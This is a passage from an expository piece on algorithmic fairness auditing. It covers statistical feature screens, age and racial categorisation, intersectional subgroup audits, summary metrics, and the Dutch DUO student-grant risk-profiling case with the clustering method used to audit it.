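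Bias that evens out the labels is harder to notice. Suppose 600 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men did good work, but managers held women to a higher standard and gave 400 people of each sex a good rating. The screen would score sex at 0. A model that reproduced those ratings would pass over 200 women who did good work, and every comparison based on the label would show no gap between the sexes. *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (2024) argues that biased labels limit most current approaches to fairness, so this weakness isn't unique to HSIC.

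Some people have no label. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that groups who missed out on opportunities in the past may rarely appear in the data, so comparing current applicants doesn't reveal that those groups were excluded. If an employer has only ever recruited at two universities, its records can't show how it would treat graduates of a third. The paper proposes examining recruitment and access as well as the model.

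### From "sensitive" to "disparity-prone"

Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte replaced "sensitive features" with "disparity-prone features" in the title and abstract of the proposal's journal version, *A statistical approach to detect disparity prone features*. The new term is a more careful name for what the screen finds because it describes a statistical pattern, while "sensitive" also implies a reason to think the pattern might be unfair.

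In 2024 the same researchers, Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte, stated directly in *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features* that a high score only indicates a potential for disparity, and that practitioners and experts in the field should then decide whether the feature is sensitive. Most of the objections above to choosing features automatically don't apply to this version.

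The 2024 method also changes the score itself. The original screen takes one feature at a time and so can't detect disparities that appear only when features are combined. The new one uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and a team's winnings are the NOCCO score of all its features taken together. The value of feature j is:

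φ_j = sum over A of [(m − |A| − 1)! |A|! ÷ m!] × [NOCCO(A and j) − NOCCO(A)]

The sum runs over every set A of the other features, where m is the number of features and |A| is the size of A. The result is the average amount that feature j adds to the score over all the orders in which the features could be added.

In the COMPAS data, for example, race alone scores 0.0812, the number of prior offences alone scores 0.1706, and the two together score 0.2079. If these were the only features, race would raise the score by 0.0812 when added first and by 0.0373 when added second, so its Shapley value would be the average, 0.059. This is lower than the score for race alone because the two features overlap. African American defendants had 4.24 prior offences on average, white defendants 2.29 and others 1.98.

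Splitting credit between two features that carry the same information makes sense when explaining a model's accuracy, but it can mislead an audit. Adding a column for prior offences to the table lowers the value for race, even though the difference in re-arrest rates between racial groups stays the same. When Pelegrina and colleagues added an exact copy of one feature to artificial data, the original and the copy received equal shares. Race could therefore look unimportant in a table with several proxies for it, because so many columns carry racial information and share the credit.

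The method reports the overlap separately, in an index of how each pair of features interacts. In the Adult data, the index shows that marital status and relationship are largely redundant, since every husband or wife is married. The index helps auditors find proxies, and they should read it alongside the values.

The published tests are encouraging but small. In COMPAS, the ranking of features by Shapley value almost perfectly matched their ranking by the gap in the trained model's accuracy, but the comparison included only three features, which would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The Adult result is stronger. With six features, the rank correlation was 0.94, so the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent features.

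Computing time limits the method in practice, because it has to score every possible set of features and the number of sets doubles with each feature added. On a laptop, COMPAS took 41 minutes for 256 sets and Adult took about five hours for 4,096. At the speed of the Adult run, the 23 features of the Taiwanese data would take more than a year. A random forest trains on a table of that size in about a minute, so screening no longer saves time over training a model, unless the model is very slow to train or someone finds a faster way to score the sets.

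Other researchers have used the same tools for related problems. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021) use Shapley values to calculate, before training, how much each feature contributes to accuracy and to discrimination, so that developers can remove the most discriminatory features. *FairSplit* (2026) uses NOCCO as a penalty during training to weaken the link between a sensitive attribute and the model's internal representation of people. Both methods start from a sensitive attribute that someone has already chosen.

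*Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers* (Pelegrina, Siraj and Duarte, 2024) examines how each feature's contribution to unfairness changes with the decision threshold. *FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2026) uses Shapley values to find the features in training data that matter most for fairness, then modifies the data.

*FairAgent* (2025) comes closest to automating the step that the 2023 screen leaves to people. Its system uses a language model to examine a dataset and recommend which attributes to treat as sensitive, based on what is known about past discrimination. This could keep an auditor from forgetting an obvious candidate. But the examples given are gender, race, age and disability status, so the system may well reproduce the usual list, and someone still has to decide whether to accept its recommendations.

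### When a feature is irrelevant

Pelegrina and colleagues conclude that when a feature scores low, developers can save effort by not correcting for a disparity that doesn't exist. This is reasonable provided someone has checked the decisions as well as the labels. They also write that the use of such features in models "should not be prohibited", but this doesn't follow from a low score. A feature that is harmless in last year's data can be harmful in next year's, and an employer that marks down a woman because of her sex has discriminated against her even if women as a group do no worse than men.

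A low score is also poor evidence that a feature has no bearing on the outcome. Liu and Ruan proved that the set of features with the highest HSIC can leave out features needed to explain the label. In their counterexample, two features each carry some information that the other lacks, but the highest-scoring set doesn't contain both. The 2023 screen ranks features individually instead of searching for the best set, so the proof doesn't refute it, but it does show that choosing features by score can exclude one that matters.

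Sex fell below the median in COMPAS, yet *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) reports a weak but statistically significant relationship between sex and re-arrest among 7,214 defendants. A feature can therefore fall below the median and still show a disparity. This doesn't make sex important, because even a small difference can be significant in a sample this large.

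A feature is irrelevant to an audit if the groups it defines get similar decisions and similar errors, and if the audit included enough people to detect a difference that would matter. In the invented audit, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between women's and men's selection rates runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so the auditor can say that sex made little or no difference to selection rates. The auditor can't draw a similar conclusion about a group of 40 people, even if the tool selected exactly 16 of them, because the interval is about 15 points either way.

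An auditor has to compare the groups to learn that a feature has no statistical link to the outcome, so the lack of a link can't be a reason to skip the comparison. It also isn't a good reason to delete the result afterwards. If the audit drops sex because the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was 1.0, a reader can't tell whether the auditor tested sex or forgot it, and next year's auditor has nothing to compare with. Reporting that women and men had the same selection rate takes one row of a table, and this is often the result people most want to see.

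The strongest evidence for using a screen comes from the Adult data. Researchers had compared the people in it by age, race and sex for years, but a routine calculation ranked marital status and relationship above all three. In COMPAS, the screen added age to the usual race and sex. The calculation is also repeatable, so two auditors with the same table and settings will get the same ranking, and neither can leave out a column because the client would rather not discuss it. An employer can also run the screen before buying or building a tool, when it is still easy to change plans.

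These advantages are greatest if the auditor screens every column, without first marking any as potentially sensitive, and then asks why each high-scoring column is linked to the label. Some links will have an innocent explanation, such as a real requirement of the job, but the employer has to show this, and can't do so from the score.

In the invented audit, years of experience would score 0.167, career gaps 0.042, and sex and race both 0. The median is 0.021, so career gaps would pass, giving an auditor who had never thought about them a reason to do so. If the employer's table also held three test results that each scored 0.1, the median would rise to 0.1 and career gaps would fail, although the tool would still select people with a gap less than half as often as everyone else. A high score is therefore a good reason to add a feature to the audit, but auditors shouldn't use a low score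 to remove a feature they already included because of the law, an interview or a complaint.

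## Drawing the categories and combining them

Once a feature is on the list, the auditor has to divide it into categories, and for age there is no obvious way to do this. Suppose that the 2,000 applicants in the invented audit fall into five age bands of 400 people:

| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 30–39 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 40–49 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
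| 50–59 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 60 and over | 400 | 80 | 20% |

An auditor who wants a single comparison of older with younger applicants has to put a boundary somewhere:

| Boundary | Younger applicants' rate | Older applicants' rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 40 | 45% | 37% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 47% | 30% | 0.64 |
| 60 | 45% | 20% | 0.44 |

The tool's decisions are the same in every row. An employer that picked the boundary after seeing the results could put it at 30 and report perfect parity, while a lawyer for a rejected 62-year-old could put it at 60 and report a ratio of 0.44. Both calculations would be correct. Low boundaries give high ratios because they put people over 60 in the same category as people in their forties, half of whom get an interview.

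### Legal, customary and data-driven boundaries

An American auditor can take the boundary from federal age discrimination law, which protects people aged 40 and over. A court will recognise this boundary, and the employer can't move it to get a better result. But in the invented audit, it gives a ratio of 0.81, which just passes the four-fifths rule, even though the tool rejects 80% of people over 60. There is no reason to expect a hiring tool to start treating people worse at the age when a statute begins to protect them. European and British law protect people of every age, so they don't supply a boundary.

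Auditors can also follow custom. Ten-year bands are familiar, and an auditor who uses the same ones every year can see whether anything has changed. But customs vary. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined nine papers that used the same data on a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. Most treated age as the sensitive feature, and they split it into two categories in three different ways. One split put people aged 25 to 60 in one category and everyone else in the other. A similar split of the invented applicants, with people aged 30 to 59 against the rest, gives a ratio of 0.64. It also puts applicants in their twenties in the disadvantaged group, although the tool selects them twice as often as the applicants over 60 in that group.

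The nine papers also differed in other choices, and in all they had used the bank data in seven different ways. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them, once by predictive performance and once by how far their error rates differed between groups. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The fairness rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, so knowing which model was fairest in one version was almost no help in predicting which was fairest in another. The age boundaries are only part of the reason. Some versions compared people by job or marital status instead of age, and a model that is fair by age need not be fair by marital status.

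The remaining option is to choose the boundary from the data, for example by trying every possible age and keeping the boundary with the largest gap. Only this method could reveal that a tool starts marking people down at 57. But a search through 40 possible boundaries will find some gap by chance even if the tool is fair, so the auditor would have to confirm the result on other applicants. The boundary with the largest gap may also change from year to year, which makes it hard to tell whether the tool has improved.

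Choosing narrow age bands before anyone sees the results avoids most of these problems, because readers can merge bands but can't split them. With the five bands above, the ratio to the best-placed bands is exactly 0.8 for people in their twenties and fifties, and 0.4 for people over 60. The legal comparison at age 40 can be added as one more row.

### Racial categories

Ages at least come in a fixed order. To compare people by race, an auditor has to decide which groups there are and who belongs to each. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers that dealt with race and fairness at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, from 2018 to 2020. Only 24 of the papers named specific racial categories, and between them they used 14 different schemes:

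| Kind of scheme | Papers (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 24 because some papers used several schemes, usually without explaining why. None used the exact categories of the US census. Only nine of the 24 gave any reason for their choice, and some of the reasons had little to do with race, such as that the data came that way or that the algorithm could handle only two groups. Three papers reported how they handled people of mixed race. One gave them their own category, one put them under "other" and one left them out.

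One researcher did all the coding, and the papers come from the first three years of a single conference, so the exact counts matter less than the lack of agreement. Simson and colleagues found much the same in a wider set of papers. Of the 59 papers that explained clearly enough how they used the six racial categories in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, 38 dropped the people in some categories, 20 merged categories, and one kept all six. Fifty-three ended up with two groups. Asian and Native American defendants appear as separate groups only in the paper that kept all six categories. These papers date from 2021 or earlier, but Simson and colleagues found that most of the practices they describe had not changed in a sample from 2023.

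Merging and dropping hide a small group in different ways. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants in racial group B belong to a small ethnic minority, and that the tool selects 10 of them and 390 of the other 900 (43%). If the auditor merges the minority into group B, the group's selection rate is 40%, the same as group A's, and the ratio is 1.0. If the auditor drops the minority, group B's rate rises to 43% and group A looks slightly worse off, with a ratio of 0.92. If the auditor keeps the minority separate, its selection rate is 10% and the ratio is 0.23.

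Merging is sometimes unavoidable with very small groups, but the auditor can still publish the number of applicants and selections in each original category.

Official categories can also hide a group. Simson and colleagues point out that US government statistics have long counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. If a tool marked down applicants with Arabic names, an audit using those categories would show a slightly lower rate for white applicants, whom auditors often use as the comparison group.

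*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) criticizes researchers for often adopting racial categories without asking where they came from or whether they suit the assessment. According to *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), these categories are unstable and grew out of inequality, so a system that uses them relies on something unfair, but a system that ignores them will reproduce existing inequality. Auditors can't avoid this problem, because they have to sort people by race to find out whether a tool treats them differently, but they can be open about how they did the sorting. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a template called CIRCSheets for recording which racial categories a developer chose and the assumptions behind the choice.

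### Equal on each feature, unequal in combination

So far the invented tool has looked perfectly even-handed by sex and by race, with a selection rate of 40% for women, men, group A and group B. All four of those figures are compatible with the following results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in group A | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Men in group A | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0.6 |
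| Women in group B | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Men in group B | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.0 |

These are intersectional groups, defined by two or more features. Women in group B have a ratio of 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold, but the comparison by sex averages them with the women in group A, and the comparison by race averages them with the men in group B. A statistical screen that scores one feature at a time would score both sex and race 0 and drop both features.

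Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a classifier accepts all black men and all white women and nobody else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people, but rejects every black woman. Such a result can arise without anyone intending it, and the researchers found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), further experiments in 2019 showed that common techniques for making models fair often equalised results on each feature but left substantial gaps between intersectional groups.

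More often, a gap appears on each feature alone and is much larger when the features are combined. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, cites a well-known test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of face recognition software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The error rates were at most 0.3% for white men, 7.1% for white women and 12.0% for Black men, but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women. Even the lowest rate for Black women was higher than the highest rates for white women and Black men added together. An audit by sex or race alone would have found a gap but badly understated its size.

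New York's rule requires results for sex and race combined, so an audit there would catch the hypothetical tool, but not one that did the same thing with sex and age combined.

### An audit of every subgroup

Kearns and colleagues proposed to check all the combinations at once. Their condition for a fair tool is that, for every group in some large collection,

share of people in the group × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate| ≤ γ

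The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. The auditor sets the tolerance γ (gamma), for example at 0.01. A parallel condition for errors uses false positive rates, and its share is the number of unsuitable applicants in the group divided by the total number of applicants.

In the invented audit the overall selection rate is 40%, which gives these values:

| Group | Share of applicants | Selection rate | Gap | Share × gap |
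|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 50% | 40% | 0 points | 0 |
| Women in group B | 25% | 30% | 10 points | 0.025 |
| Women in group A | 25% | 50% | 10 points | 0.025 |
| Aged 60 and over | 20% | 20% | 20 points | 0.040 |
| A group of 40, never selected | 2% | 0% | 40 points | 0.008 |

Multiplying the last column by 2,000 gives how many more or fewer interviews a group gets than it would at the average rate. Women in group B get 50 fewer, and people over 60 get 80 fewer. With a tolerance of 0.01, each of these gaps makes the tool unfair, and so does the advantage of women in group A.

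Kearns and colleagues weight groups by size because the rates of tiny groups are unreliable. With this weighting, the amount of data an audit needs grows with the number of features rather than the far larger number of groups. They also require each group to be defined by a fairly simple rule about the sensitive features, such as "women in group B over 50" or a points score above some threshold. Without this limit, an auditor could look at the results, define a group as the people the tool got wrong, and find any imperfect tool unfair to that group.

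Checking one group takes a single calculation, but the number of groups doubles with every yes-or-no feature, so with dozens of features no computer can check them all. Kearns and colleagues showed that there is probably no shortcut that always works. They proved that finding a badly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in which a computer has to find a simple rule that predicts something slightly better than chance. In an audit, the rule has to predict the tool's decisions from the sensitive features alone.

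Their example of black men and white women shows the connection. A rule based only on sex or race alone predicts the classifier's decisions no better than a coin toss. The rule "reject black women and accept everyone else" is right 75% of the time, because the classifier does treat black women differently. (The formal equivalence covers classifiers that accept half of all applicants.) Under standard assumptions about computing, no fast method can find the best such rule in every case.

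Ordinary methods such as logistic regression nevertheless do well on many learning problems that are hard in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to audit and train models on crime data with 18 protected attributes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the same assessment eight years later. Anyone can confirm by counting that a group found by such a method is badly treated, but a search that finds no such group doesn't show that none exists, because the method may have missed it.

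Computing limits have also shaped which features researchers treat as protected. Abdu and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Kearns and others that counted only two attributes as protected, the percentages of white and of black people in each community, because more would have made an exhaustive audit too slow. That was a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but Kearns and colleagues, who are the leading critics of auditing too few groups, limited their own list for convenience.

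### How far to divide people

An employer with 2,000 applicants will run out of people long before it runs out of computing power. Suppose the auditor has five features with three categories each. Taken all together they make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 groups, with about eight applicants apiece, and one more selection would change a group's rate by 12 percentage points. Groups that combine fewer features are larger:

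| Features combined | Number of groups | Average applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 667 |
| Two | 90 | 222 |
| Three | 270 | 74 |
| Four | 405 | 25 |
| Five | 243 | 8 |

Real features often have more than three categories. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups for a European audit with three yes-or-no features, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, even without including age.

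Kong argues that anyone who defines fairness as equal results across such groups faces a dilemma. For example, a company's hiring tool might learn from 25 years of records to favor white men over Asian women. Dividing applicants by race and sex would reveal this. But the tool might also favor Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees over Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The auditor would then have to decide whether to treat the second set of men as a group in need of protection too.

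If the answer is always yes, the auditor keeps dividing until every group is one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already make more than a billion groups, most of them empty. The audit was meant to examine race or sex, but a comparison of individuals shows nothing specific about either. Kong thinks any earlier stopping point will be arbitrary, and Kearns and colleagues set out to prevent arbitrary choices of groups.

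Kong considers two rules for when to stop dividing people into groups and rejects both. An auditor could use only the features that the law protects, but the law took a long time to recognise sexual orientation and gender identity. Or the auditor could stop when groups become too small for reliable statistics. That would exclude people who are rare in the data because of past discrimination, and it wouldn't help people whose group has no category in the data at all. Kong quotes the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, on airport body scanners. The operator has to press a button for male or female, and the machine raises an alarm for Costanza-Chock either way. Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers if the system has no such category.

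Kong is right that the size of a group doesn't show whether it matters, but an auditor can have other reasons for deciding where to stop combining features. The company in the example hardly ever promoted Asian women, which is a good reason to examine them separately. There is no similar reason to examine West Coast graduates separately unless someone can explain why the tool would mistreat them or what wrong it would do them. Another auditor might draw the line elsewhere, as with body weight, but could give reasons for it. The audit can also list the combinations too small to test, as it does with features for which there are no data.

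For the hiring tool, this might mean reporting all 90 pairs, but only those combinations of three features that an interview, a complaint or the tool's design gives reason to suspect.

### Giving small groups the same standard

Himmelreich and colleagues mention Kong only in passing, but much of their paper concerns how to treat small groups. They agree that weighting by size is a mistake. In the table above, the tool never selects anyone from a group of 40 people, yet the group's value of 0.008 is within the tolerance of 0.01. At that tolerance, the tool could reject every member of any group of up to 50 applicants and still count as fair. This violates what Himmelreich and colleagues call "minimal justice", the principle that the standard must not be lower for some groups, particularly those that already suffer discrimination, than for others.

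They also require a metric to apply one idea of fairness consistently and not to reward bad behaviour. Weighting by size can reward bad behaviour. Suppose the employer finds records of another 40 applicants from the same group, all rejected. The group now makes up 80 of 2,040 applicants, its value rises to 0.015, and the tool fails, although it works exactly as before. If these were new applicants, a worse result would make some sense, because the tool would have harmed more people. But if they had applied all along and the employer had not recorded their group, the employer had been getting a better result because of the missing records.

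Their alternative drops equality as the goal and asks whether every group gets enough. The auditor chooses a minimum, such as selecting 70% of capable applicants, and calculates a range for each group:

rate ± 1.64 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of people)

There are two versions of the test. The "optimist" presumes that the tool is fair and fails it only if some group's whole range is below the minimum. The "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and passes it only if every group's whole range is above the minimum. With a minimum of 70%, three groups might fare like this:

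| Capable applicants | Selected | Rate | Range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 71–79% | Pass | Pass |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 50–100% | Pass | Fail |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 21–79% | Pass | Fail |

Both versions satisfy minimal justice because they hold every group to the same minimum. But for a group of eight, the auditor's starting presumption almost entirely determines the outcome. The formula is also unreliable at the extremes. If the tool selects all eight, the range has no width, so even the pessimist passes the tool. The same would happen in a group with only one capable applicant, if that applicant got an interview. Himmelreich and colleagues present their tests as illustrations, and a real audit would need a better formula for small numbers.

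The optimist's version could tempt an employer to collect less data, since an imprecise result counts in the tool's favour. To test this, the researchers trained models on growing amounts of data from 18 standard datasets, adding people from the worst-served group, and found that both scores tended to rise. This is reassuring for a developer, whose model improves with more data. It is less informative for an auditor, who examines a finished tool, because more data about that tool will only narrow the range.

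Requiring a minimum for each group instead of equality between groups also has a drawback. A tool that selected 95% of capable men and 75% of capable women would meet a 70% minimum if both groups were large, but many people would still call it unfair. The proposal also doesn't answer Kong's question about which groups to examine, since its tests apply to "all relevant groups".

### Whether the features interact

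When women in group B do badly, the cause might be a penalty for being a woman plus a penalty for belonging to group B, or it might be a penalty that applies only to women in group B. Legal scholars and social theorists who write about intersectionality are mainly interested in the second. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025), Kanubala and Valera tested whether the usual metrics can distinguish the two.

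They measure the part that separate penalties can't explain with an interaction term. For the invented tool it is:

interaction = rate for women in A − rate for men in A − rate for women in B + rate for men in B

This gives 50 − 30 − 30 + 50 = 40 percentage points. Now compare a second tool that favours women over men by 10 points and group A over group B by 10 points, with no interaction:

| | Invented tool | Second tool |
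|---|---|---|
| Women in group A | 50% | 50% |
| Men in group A | 30% | 40% |
| Women in group B | 30% | 40% |
| Men in group B | 50% | 30% |
| Ratio of men to women, or lower to higher | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Ratio of lowest to highest group | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Largest share × gap | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Interaction | 40 points | 0 points |

The combined ratio is the same for both tools, and so is the measure of Kearns and colleagues, but an audit by sex alone would show a disparity only in the second tool.

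Kanubala and Valera ran a larger version of this comparison on invented loan decisions. They created five datasets of 10,000 people each: one with no bias, one with bias on a single feature, one with separate biases on two features, one with bias only through the interaction of the two, and one with both separate biases and interaction. All four metrics they applied rose as either the separate biases or the interaction bias grew stronger, so an auditor can't tell from a high score which kind is present. The scores were also higher for separate biases than for interaction alone, so the researchers conclude that the metrics are less sensitive to truly intersectional discrimination.

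The first finding is convincing, and the arithmetic above supports it. The second depends on how much bias of each kind the researchers added, and there is no natural way to make those amounts equal. Their interaction dataset also doesn't isolate the interaction as their definition requires. It changes the outcome only for people who belong to both groups, such as Black women, but this also shifts the averages for all women and for all Black people. A comparison by sex alone would therefore detect part of the bias, unlike in the invented audit. Because the researchers rescaled each metric so that its lowest score became 0, the near-zero scores for the unbiased data show only that these scores were the lowest.

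The distinction can decide a legal case. Kanubala and Valera cite *Parris v Trinity College Dublin*, about a pension scheme that paid a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until Parris was over 60. In 2016 the European Court of Justice held that the scheme did not discriminate by age or by sexual orientation, and that the two together could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone. Under that reasoning, a woman in group B whom the invented tool rejected would have a weak case, since neither women overall nor group B overall fares worse than others.

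An auditor can show the difference by publishing all four rates, so that readers can calculate the interaction. The rates won't show what caused it. To find the cause, Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods, which require assumptions about how sex, race, education and income affect one another.

### One score for many groups

Four rates are easy to read and make only six pairs to compare, but 243 groups make 29,403 pairs. Developers choosing between models and regulators setting a limit often ask for one number instead. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) describes three decisions involved in reducing many results to one. The auditor has to decide whether to compare each group with every other group or with the average, how to combine the gaps into a score, and whether some gaps should carry more weight.

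Most researchers use the largest gap between any two groups, often without discussing it. There are many alternatives, and the two tools above show how much the choice can matter:

| Summary score | Invented tool | Second tool | Which looks fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between two groups | 20 points | 20 points | Neither |
| Average gap over the six pairs | 13 points | 10 points | Second tool |
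| Pairs more than 5 points apart | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Invented tool |

Monnier and colleagues found the same thing with trained models. They fitted seven common types of model to the Adult income data, measured the true positive rate for ten groups by sex and race, and ranked the models with a range of summary scores. Each model ranked fairest under at least one score, so a vendor with any of them could find a respectable score that put it first. One model ranked first when scored by its largest gap and last when scored by the number of gaps above a threshold.

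Some of that disagreement may be noise, because few people in the Adult data are neither white nor black, which leaves six of the ten groups small and their rates uncertain. But the researchers also compared the scores on 1,000 sets of randomly generated rates, which small samples don't affect. The rankings agreed fairly well with four groups, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.87. With eight groups the correlations fell to between 0.49 and 0.79, and they mostly kept falling as the number of groups rose towards 20. An audit's verdict therefore tends to depend more on the choice of summary formula when the auditor divides people into more groups.

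The earlier dispute about small groups also applies to weighting. An auditor can give more weight to large groups because their rates are more reliable, or to small groups because they may be more vulnerable. Monnier and colleagues consider either choice legitimate if there is a reason for it. They suggest considering the harm first. For a tool that helps decide who goes to jail, they would count only the large gaps, so that no group bears a much higher risk of wrongful detention. For broad income inequality, they would add up all the gaps, including the small ones.

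That is sensible advice for a developer who needs a single number for an automated process, provided that the developer picks the score before seeing which model does best. An audit can usually report more than one number. A summary adds little when there are four groups, but with 90 it can help a reader decide which results to look at first, as long as the audit also publishes all 90 rates and the number of people behind each.

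## Searching for disadvantaged groups that nobody listed or recorded

An auditor can compare groups only by features that somebody thought of and recorded. Many employers hold no data on religion or ethnicity, and European privacy law makes both hard to collect. Auditors can still look for unequal treatment with an unsupervised search, in which software looks through the recorded features for groups with unusual outcomes without being told which groups to compare. They can also guess the missing feature from proxies such as names and addresses. Developers can try to protect the worst-served group when they train a model, without identifying its members. After a Dutch scandal over student grants, researchers had a rare chance to check an unsupervised search against official statistics.

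### The Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* puts the difference at €2,300 a year. Some students claim the larger grant while still living at home, and from 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency, known as DUO, gave recipients a risk score to help decide whom to investigate. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, set out the formula:

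risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for certain discrepancies between registered ages. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. For example, a 19-year-old living seven kilometres from her parents got 65 points before the education factor was applied. Her final score was 78 (high risk) if she was in lower vocational education, but 52 (medium risk) if she was at university.

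DUO staff then went through the list by hand and chose whom to visit. Inspectors came unannounced, and DUO could reclaim the money and impose a fine.

The formula didn't use anyone's origins. In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about the students they were defending against DUO, and 367 of the 376 had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that DUO hired to investigate. But students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes earlier concerns, dating back to 2010, among DUO employees and lawyers that the agency didn't properly investigate. The minister stopped the system in June 2023.

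The first investigators had no records of students' backgrounds and relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied figures on where DUO's students and their parents were born. It released only totals for groups, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to compare students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, with students of Dutch origin:

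| What happened in 2014 | How much likelier for students with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| The formula rated them high risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| They had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

Education and distance caused the disparity in the formula's ratings. In 2014, 63% of students in lower vocational education had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The education minister told parliament that distance had an effect because the children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents, on average, than students without a migration background (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024). Age reduced the disparity, because the formula gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background tended to be older, but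 it didn't cancel out the effects of education and distance.

The gap grew considerably when staff chose among the students the formula had rated high risk. They selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggests that working instructions, such as the one to skip student houses, may have contributed to the gap.

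Random checks in 2014 and 2017 showed that two of the three features in DUO's formula, age and education, did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. The third, distance, predicted it well enough only for some distances and only for students in higher education. Nobody knows whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often than others, because DUO checked them so much more that its records don't allow a fair comparison, and the random samples were too small.

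The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. That November, Ministerie van OCW announced a €61 million plan, with €47 million to reverse the fines and reclaimed grants of about 10,000 students and €14 million for running costs. Damages came later, when the minister accepted in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) that the state was liable and set aside another €80 million, about half of it for running costs. Students whom DUO had penalised can get €2,000 plus interest, and some 12,000 who had a visit but no penalty can get €500. The government accepts that some of this money will go to people who did cheat, because DUO obtained the evidence against them unlawfully.

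### How the clustering works

Holstege and colleagues wanted to know whether software could have found the problem without help from the statistics office. They adapted bias-aware clustering, a method Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published in 2021 for recommendation systems. Four of the seven researchers work for Algorithm Audit, which distributes the software for free, so they were testing their own product.

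The auditor supplies a table of people and their recorded features, the system's decisions, and a metric. In this case the metric was whether the formula had rated a student high risk. The search then goes as follows:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one in which the metric varies most, measured by its standard deviation.
3. Split it in two by grouping people whose recorded features are alike. For categories, the software uses k-modes, which describes each half by its most common values and puts each person in the half they match best.
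4. Keep the split if both halves reach a minimum size and at least one has an average on the metric as high as the original cluster's.
5. Repeat until there is no cluster left to try.

With a yes-or-no metric, the standard deviation is √(r × (1 − r)), where r is the share of the cluster with a "yes". It is highest when that share is half. The condition on averages in step 4 never blocks a split, because the average of a whole always lies between the averages of its two parts. Only the minimum size can therefore stop the search.

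In the invented audit, the metric could be rejection. If the first split happened to separate the 400 applicants with a career gap from the other 1,600, the rejection rates would be 80% for the 400 and 55% for the 1,600, with standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.50. The software would try to split the 1,600 next because their results vary more.

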